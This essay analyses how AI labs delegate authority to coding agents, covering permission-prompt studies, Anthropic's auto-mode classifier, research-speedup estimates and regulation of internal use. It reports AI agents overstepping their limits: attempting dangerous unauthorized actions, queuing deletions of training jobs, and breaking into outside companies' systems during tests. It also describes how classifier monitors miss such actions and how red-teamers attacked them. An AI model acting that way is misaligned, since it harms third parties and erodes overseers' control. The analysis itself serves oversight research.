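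Claude can present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the gap exists because people can reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Some may also come from how much information people see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of edits give a reviewer the most information, while the usual permission prompt is a raw command on a single line.

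The text of an approval request can be close to meaningless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects clear, so approval can fail even when the person reads the prompt.

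### One dangerous command

To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

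The testers blocked 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
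| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the testers would let about 864 through and auto mode about 110. If each command had to get past both, about 104 would get through, so adding a human like these testers to auto mode would stop only about six more.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed the same. The drop looks very much like complacency, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

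The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but that rate probably doesn't carry over to engineers at a lab. A tester in a practice project has nothing to lose, whereas an engineer has a strong reason to stop a command that would delete her own team's training data, and she may recognize the file names. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result in a post explaining why it was making that product the default. Still, even if engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly half.

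A smaller experiment from outside the company also found people approving things they shouldn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for as those actions came up. Letting participants write their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than either having them approve each action or leaving the review to a model.

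### Attention to the plan, not the command

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and people seem more discriminating in these answers than in the experiments. Practitioners were fairly comfortable with giving agents limited, low-risk access but were stricter about sensitive data, privileged accounts and destructive actions. How closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, how much harm a mistake could do, and how much time they had, which is unrelated to the agent's record. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

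*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how they reviewed both their agents' code and their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The effects of those actions might never appear in the code these developers reviewed.

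Wu and colleagues also found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. This counts against the argument from demonstrated reliability. Agents are better at some kinds of work than others, so if developers were basing authority on agents' track records, each developer should have given agents more autonomy for some kinds of work than for others. Instead, some developers seem to be more lenient in general. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and others, in which the autonomy developers said they would accept did vary by task. Perhaps developers know how they ought to distinguish between tasks but don't do so in practice.

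Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This could be a small-scale case of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people hear of problems, see that nothing terrible follows and carry on. It could equally be that people who review agents' actions less closely run into more incidents. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so neither explanation deserves much confidence.

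The evidence suggests that experienced users keep supervising agents, but mostly check the direction of the work. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Rejecting a plan is the same kind of check. In the training-pipeline example, an engineer might review the plans carefully, rejecting one that rewrites the whole data loader and approving a better one. An hour later, she might approve a command without checking it, even though it wasn't in the plan and deletes the copies she would need to restart the run.

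For individual commands, then, habit explains more than earned trust does. It is uncertain how far this applies to lab staff. Anthropic has a set of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. In some of them an employee refused the action, so staff do catch some of these attempts, but Anthropic hasn't published how many they approved.

### When an AI system does the approving

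Auto mode is Anthropic's answer to this problem. Claude can read and search files without approval, and it can edit files inside the project because people can review those edits afterwards. Almost everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which is itself a Claude model. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that check would block. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, which is more than users would tolerate. The longer review reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through a few dangerous actions that the quick check would have blocked.

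The classifier is given the user's request and the action Claude is trying to run. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from it so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person, and if nobody is there the session ends.

The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous. Judging what a vague instruction permits is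 harder, and is probably closer to what goes wrong in practice.

Auto mode narrows an agent's authority for someone who used bypass mode, because a classifier now checks actions that nothing checked before. For someone who read every command carefully, it widens the agent's authority, and Anthropic concedes that for such a person it is "arguably a regression". Most users seem to fall somewhere between. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a person who approves by reflex has kept the formal authority and given the real authority to the agent. Auto mode moves some of that real authority from the agent to the classifier, rather than back to the person.

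Auto mode also lets agents run for longer, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. The extra work creates more chances for something to go wrong. But based on the experiment's numbers, Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to miss as many as the testers did. However, auto mode would let through roughly twice as many as a reviewer who missed only one in 20, even if agents did no extra work.

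Anthropic had a model grade the harm in user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. That favors auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded in bypass mode, so the models themselves were providing nearly all of the protection.

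A blind spot in a shared classifier affects everyone who uses it, whereas human reviewers overlook different things. But improving the classifier also helps all its users at once. After Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the limits of practice and training, there is no comparable fix for human attention.

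Many developers also seem to want other kinds of controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers requested agents with firm limits, visible behavior or reversible actions in more than half of their responses. These resemble the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and they would still help when both the person and the classifier miss something.

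Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but fewer people will be in the habit of reviewing. By November 12, 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). People who see only a few prompts a week may read them more attentively, as the testers presumably did at the start of their sessions. But even at the start, the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

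## Whether automated research makes human approval the bottleneck

An engineer can answer a permission prompt in a few seconds, but may need hours to review a large code change or decide which of twenty possible experiments should get the computing power. Those hours hardly mattered when writing the code took weeks. Once agents write it overnight, a lab may spend most of its time waiting for people. According to the fast-delegation case, the lab will then let agents proceed without human approval.

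### The arithmetic

The prediction rests on a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of a lab's work by a factor of k. If the work used to take one unit of time, the part that AI doesn't touch still takes 1 − s, and the rest now takes s/k. The lab as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents can do 90 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times as fast, their part takes nine hours and the rest still takes ten. The project then takes 19 hours, which makes it about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the other ten hours would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times.

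If people spend those ten hours directing and checking the work, their share of the project's time has grown from a tenth to more than half. The speedup from removing them depends on how fast the agents are.

| Speed of the agents | Project with ten human hours | Project without them | Gain from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 55 hours | 45 hours | 1.2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 19 hours | 9 hours | 2.1 times |
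| 100 times as fast | 10.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 12 times |

A lab gives up very little by keeping people in charge while its agents are slow, so its behavior at that stage is weak evidence of what it will do when agents are much faster.

The human part is also fixed in the formula, but people have more to review when agents produce more. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code. Staff also had far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so choosing between them became a bigger job. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes, roughly as the fast-delegation case would predict, but engineers still direct and review Claude's work.

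### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Claude does most of the work on these tasks, though people still supervise it and approve the output. Anthropic's own models rated Claude's share of the work. A model might overrate another copy of itself, or miss from the record that an engineer solved the hard part in conversation. The share of the work also doesn't measure how important that work was.

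People approve the work Claude leads, so the rise from under 1% to 26% shows them moving from doing research to supervising it. The rise doesn't show them giving up supervision, and if anything it gives them more to supervise.

The formula also limits the speedup from this share alone. If Claude-led tasks made up 26% of the lab's working time and Claude did them instantly, the lab would work only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

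Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one. They would have access comparable to its internal risk teams' and could report incidents. An independent rating of even a small sample of tasks would make the 26% much easier to interpret.

### How much of the human part Claude could do

*When AI builds itself*, the June essay in which Anthropic described the code-review bottleneck, also reports measurements of Claude's research ability. Claude's results are strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it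 about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't imply a 52-fold gain in a real training run. But they suggest that k is rising quickly for this kind of work.

In a more open-ended project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

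Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours together, a tenth of the agents' total, so the comparison is somewhat less lopsided than it looks. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment within those limits, and Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played.

The method then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which illustrates the purpose of approval. A 97% score shows that an agent met the rubric's criteria, but somebody still has to find out whether the result holds where the lab wants to use it.

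Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that steer an investigation. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It gave various models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

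Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the results don't show that Claude now chooses better than the researchers overall. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates are accurate, a lab that let Mythos Preview make all of these choices would come out ahead only if more than about two thirds of its researchers' choices were of the weaker sort. Each percentage based on the 129 moments could also be off by eight or nine points from chance alone.

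A lab could have Claude suggest a next step whenever a researcher seems stuck, which would give it some of the benefit without handing over the decision. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of improving judgment and says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals itself, which seems about right. The improvement over five months is more informative than either win rate because the researcher's choices stayed the same while the models changed.

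### How much faster the whole lab goes

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the same kinds of project. By the formula, output can quadruple only if AI speeds up at least three quarters of the work. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

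METR (2026) ran into the same problem in its own survey. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they had past findings about overestimation in mind. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also objected to the company's use of a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

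Even accurate answers would measure output per person, but a lab's research also depends on computing power. Ten researchers who each prepare four times as many experiments still share the same chips. This may partly explain why Anthropic's estimates for the company as a whole are lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

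The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

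METR read the private version during an eleven-week investigation at the company. The estimate of a roughly doubled pace, which the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

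The source of the speedup matters more for the question of approval. Globaia, summarizing the assessment, reports that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic describe "signs of life". This matches the calculation from the 26% figure, and it means that a lab can roughly double its pace while people remain involved in the most important work.

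Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The size of the speedup has consequences for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. First, capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

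Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

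The threshold concerns the pace of progress, so it is a poor indicator of whether people still approve the work. A lab could cross it while people approved every experiment, or hand most approvals to AI agents while progress stayed slow.

The length of the tasks that agents can do affects approval more directly. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models complete half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If an engineer who used to approve a day's work in eight pieces now approves it all at once, each approval covers eight times as much work, and her lab has given the agent more authority without changing any rule. She also has good reason to review the work closely if the agent fails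 at half of such long tasks.

### Why removing people might not help much

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as AI automates some parts of AI research, other parts will hold it back, including some that no lab can speed up by reorganizing. Research on medicines, for example, needs trials that can't be rushed. Anthropic similarly concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. It also lists chip production, the electricity grid and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits on AI progress itself.

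These limits reduce the time a lab would save by removing people. The earlier example assumed that people fill all ten of the remaining hours. Suppose instead that experiments running on chips take six of those hours and people spend the other four directing and checking. With agents ten times as fast, removing the people would cut the project from 19 hours to 15, a speedup of about 1.3 times instead of 2.1. The lab would give up all its human checks for a modest improvement, and if chips are the limit, it would do better to buy more of them.

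Scarce computing power also makes review worth paying for. Suppose a researcher's hour costs the lab $200 and reviewing a proposed experiment takes an hour. If each experiment would use $10,000 of computing, review pays for itself as long as it stops more than one worthless experiment in every 50 it examines. For a $100 experiment, review costs more than it could save. So a lab that cares only about money would let agents run small experiments freely and have somebody review the large ones, as the normal-technology view predicts.

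But the calculation favors the cheapest reviewer, which needn't be a person. If an AI reviewer stopped just as many worthless experiments for $2 each, the same lab would use it for the large experiments as well. People keep the job only as long as they notice things that the AI reviewer misses. In Anthropic's test, the moments when the researcher's choice was already strong suggest that people still notice such things, but the next few models could change that. A lab might also value human review for safety, but that reason doesn't depend on whether the review saves money.

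There is little sign so far that outside limits are about to take hold. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.) This weakens the reply as a forecast for 2027 but doesn't refute the longer-term claim, because a lab may not notice a limit until it reaches it.

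It also slightly weakens the fast-delegation case. If human approval were already slowing Anthropic badly, METR should have noticed the bottleneck. Either people are keeping up better than the company's remarks on code review suggest, or the company has dealt with the problem by having them check less, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give a longer account of the two camps' disagreement in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the July 2025 workshop that brought the camps together. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research center that hosted the workshop. They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four of these pictures, two of them adapted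 from diagrams by Kapoor.

| Picture | What happens to AI progress | What happens to people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, until research goes a thousand times as fast | Their involvement and understanding fall toward zero |
| Fizzle | Capabilities level off early, because further gains cost too much | AI does a growing share of it anyway |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do set a manageable pace | They stay closely involved |
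| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast | They keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do |

We can't infer how much authority a lab has given its agents from how fast its models improve. In the "fizzle" scenario, a lab hands most of its research over to agents and gets little progress in return, while in the "expanding pie" scenario, progress is rapid and people are still central to it.

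Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to favor the other side. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other side blamed clumsy software that developers would soon fix. Similarly, one side sees a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an acceleration, while the other replies that labs have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, so they will reach the next obstacle sooner.

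The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which looks like the start of an explosion. But METR's measurements mostly cover well-specified tasks, and AI still makes few important contributions alone, as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic's surplus of ideas that nobody has time to pursue might even be evidence for the expanding pie, as long as Claude remains worse than people at choosing among them.

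The most useful observation for questions of authority would be how a lab divides its computing power between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. Toner and colleagues suggest that this ratio could show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research taste. It would be hard to dismiss, because computing is expensive and leaders are unlikely to spend it on ideas they don't believe in. They also propose tracking how often people review different tasks or intervene in them. If intervention became rare on cheap tasks but stayed common on expensive ones, that would support the argument from demonstrated reliability.

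Other signs concern people's jobs. If researchers kept taking on new kinds of work as AI absorbed the old ones, the expanding pie would look more likely. If a lab laid off junior engineers and hired more research scientists, it would probably expect AI to take over engineering before it takes over the choice of what to study. But hiring may change too slowly to give much warning, because in a fast transition AI could sideline employees well before a lab stopped paying them.

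Toner and colleagues also rank research tasks by level, from engineering to conducting experiments to proposing experiments to strategy and leadership. Data about the top level may appear only shortly before full automation, so the researchers suggest tracking how long AI takes to advance through each lower level. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude is strong at engineering and conducting experiments and has begun to propose experiments, at least when people define the problem.

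### From a research task to a release decision

An agent that designs its own experiments has authority over a research task, but it might have no say over how much computing power the lab uses, which large models the lab trains or when the lab releases them. Delegating those decisions quickly would be far more serious, because one mistake could waste months of work or reach hundreds of millions of users.

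| Authority over | What the evidence from Anthropic shows |
|---|---|
| A research task | Agents design and run experiments on problems that people choose, and people approve the results |
| A computing budget | Agents used about $18,000 of computing in the safety project; nothing indicates that they decide how much a project gets |
| A training run | Agents diagnose faults in live jobs and can issue commands that affect them; people still decide which models to train |
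| A release | People decide |

Only the first row has good evidence of delegation. The evidence for the third is mixed, since an agent with access to the cluster can ruin a training run without having any right to decide about it. When Claude queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs, nobody had asked it to decide whether those jobs should continue. For the second and fourth rows, the evidence is mostly the absence of reports that agents decide, plus Pistillo and colleagues' finding that people at the labs still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Labs disclose so little about their internal approvals that the absence of reports is only moderately reassuring.

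So far, people have kept the expensive decisions, as the normal-technology view predicts, but human approval has come under strain in code review, where the fast-delegation case predicts it. Labs have not yet faced the situation in the last row of the first table, in which agents work a hundred times as fast and removing people would make research many times faster.

People could also keep the right to make the large decisions but lose much of their control over them. A lab's leaders rely on evaluations, summaries and recommendations when they decide whether to release a model, and agents could write more of these each year. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to be harder for people to follow and to leave less time for review. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A release committee that understood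 the work as poorly could still reject a model, but it would have trouble explaining why.

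## Whether competition loosens a lab's controls and outside rules tighten them

When a person has to approve an agent's work, the lab loses time. Under the fast-delegation case, a lab will stop accepting that loss once a rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent's mistakes are expensive too, so dropping a useful control is bad business. Both arguments fit into one inequality. A lab that thinks only about money loosens a control when

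V > p × L × s

V is the value of the time it saves, p is the added probability of an accident, L is the total loss if the accident happens, and s is the share of that loss the lab bears.

Suppose a lab requires a person to approve every agent job that can connect to the internet. Dropping the rule would save $2 million of staff time a year, but it would also add a 1% chance each year that the agents break into other companies' systems and do $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million. A lab that had to pay for all the damage would keep the rule, but one that expected to pay for only a fifth of it would drop the rule, because its own expected cost would be $1 million. With the same agents and the same danger, the lab would drop the rule whenever it expected to pay for less than 40% of the damage.

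We now assume that the lab has a rival, and that if only one of them drops the rule, that lab moves faster and takes $6 million a year of the other's business. We also assume that the law makes each lab pay for all the damage its agents do. The table shows the first lab's yearly gain or loss, compared with both labs keeping the rule.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
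| Lab keeps the rule | $0 | −$6 million |
| Lab drops the rule | +$3 million | −$3 million |

Whatever the rival does, the lab is $3 million better off without the rule. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it, and each ends up $3 million worse off than if both had kept it. Full liability doesn't prevent this, because part of what a lab gains by dropping the rule comes at the expense of its rival, not of accident victims. Full liability would be enough if less than $3 million of business were at stake. Above that amount, keeping the rule in place requires a penalty larger than the damage, or a rule that binds both labs.

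Nobody knows p for a real agent, and a lab that underestimates p will loosen a control too early even if the lab pays for every accident. V also depends on the alternatives to that control. Auto mode gave Anthropic a less burdensome substitute for human approval, which reduced the benefit of having no check at all.

### Safety races in other industries

Narayanan and Kapoor think that races like this are common and that regulators know how to end them. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. Companies in these industries could leave the costs of poor safety to workers and customers, who had trouble judging how dangerous a workplace or product was. They argue that the races ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs.

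They mention several ways of doing this, which affect the inequality differently. Liability raises s, and so do labels and certificates, because customers stop buying products they can recognize as unsafe. Inspection and mandatory standards take the decision away from every company at once, so they would work even in the two-lab example, where liability alone fails. The claim that a race ends once companies pay for their accidents therefore seems too strong for a market where a small lead wins a lot of business. People disagree about whether AI is such a market, but labs behave as if a lead is worth a great deal.

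The essay's main example is self-driving cars. It compared four companies in April 2025, and some of their fortunes have changed since.

| Company | Safety practices, according to the essay | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary transparency and the best safety outcomes | Offers paid driverless rides in several American cities; recalled its software in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses |
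| Cruise | More aggressive deployment and worse outcomes | Lost its California driverless permits in October 2023; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Tesla | Aggressive, with frequent accusations that it uses customers as testers | Began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025; two months later a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash |
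| Uber | A notoriously lax safety culture | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers rides in Waymo's cars |

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that good safety practices helped cause the market success. Cruise is the best evidence for this. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended its permits about three weeks later. Tesla fits less well because it has expanded its service while fighting lawsuits. Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. But the Cruise case does show how a company can be disciplined for poor safety. The injury happened on a public street, everyone knew whose car had caused it, and a regulator could take the cars off the road with one decision.

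By contrast, market forces did little to make social media companies careful. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference mainly to how much harder it is to identify the cause of social media's harms. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much a feed contributes to a teenager's depression. Carmakers also operate under safety standards developed over more than a century, although in the early decades nobody expected manufacturers to be responsible for safety.

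### Whether a lab's agents are more like cars or news feeds

If an internal agent ruins a training run, the lab pays for the wasted computing and loses months to its rivals. The lab bears close to 100% of the loss, so it has a stronger incentive to be careful than a carmaker has. This may be why people still make the decisions about large training runs.

A break-in at another company has a definite victim and a cause that can be found in the logs, but those logs belong to the lab. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. The company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search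 missed some transcripts, including one that recorded a January 2026 break-in, which Anthropic discovered only in August, when staff were assembling material to share with METR.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A car company would rarely have to search its own records to find seven months' worth of crashes. Anthropic notified the affected companies and published its findings, which did some harm to its reputation that a lab could have avoided by never searching.

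Harm would be hardest to trace if it came from a flaw that an agent introduced into the next model. If that model later gave millions of people slightly worse advice, or was slightly easier to trick, nobody could readily connect the damage to an edit the agent had made a year earlier. This resembles the case of social media, so the inequality predicts that a lab will underinvest in checking such work.

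The comparison with cars is therefore strongest for accidents a lab would want to prevent anyway. For other accidents, someone outside the lab must be able to find out what happened.

### What the law requires of internal use

In their January 2026 study, Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, and the proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. California's law took effect that month, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

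| Rules | What they ask about internal use | What applies only on external release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published plan for assessing catastrophic risk from internal use; confidential summaries every quarter; most serious incidents reported within 15 days | Public transparency reports on new models |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Nearly the same, with 72 hours for incidents; developers must also register with the state | Public transparency reports on new models |
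| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Code, training data and model weights on request | The ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules |

Some legal rules therefore apply to internal use. Both state laws specifically cover the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, which is the danger with an agent that has broad access. But the public learns little from these laws, because the summaries go to regulators in confidence. Regulators don't receive the evaluation data behind the summaries and cannot independently check whether they are accurate.

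Kwon and Casper also note that the state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could mean how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. In Europe, the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its exemption for scientific research probably doesn't extend to using AI to build commercial models. Kwon and Casper think the Act therefore covers most internal agents, though no one has tested this interpretation.

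Timing is another difficulty, because these rules work best when a company releases a finished product on a particular day. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February by retraining it and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. Authority can grow in the same way. A lab might let an agent read the cluster's logs this week, restart a failed job next month and launch new jobs by the summer, with no obvious point at which the lab "deploys" it.

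Under the federal bill, officials could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first need to know that the company had something worth asking for. New York's register of developers helps a little because it shows the state which companies to ask, but not what their internal systems can do. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site at power plants.

According to Kwon and Casper, none of these rules specifies which actions an agent may take without approval. They mostly require labs to describe their own precautions. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework does face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, and the risk of a fine can also give companies a reason to promise less.

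Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks something like this happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his complaints, including that Anthropic was the first lab to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needs flexibility. Both could be right, because a company can have good reasons to avoid a rigid legal promise even though the public loses the protection it would have given.

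Lawmakers are also slow. The Transformer article *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* pointed out in January that California passed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT came out, even though the law requires little more than transparency. It criticized Amodei for proposing transparency first and binding rules later while predicting extremely powerful AI within one or two years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if companies adopted AI in consequential work before regulators could intervene. They had seen no examples as of April 2025, but labs' own use of agents in 2026 may be one.

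### Checks that labs accept voluntarily

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes well beyond the state laws' public requirements. It covers models the company hasn't released, and it argues that serious harm from the company's models is unlikely because they probably lack strong hidden capabilities, severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from more ordinary misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use.

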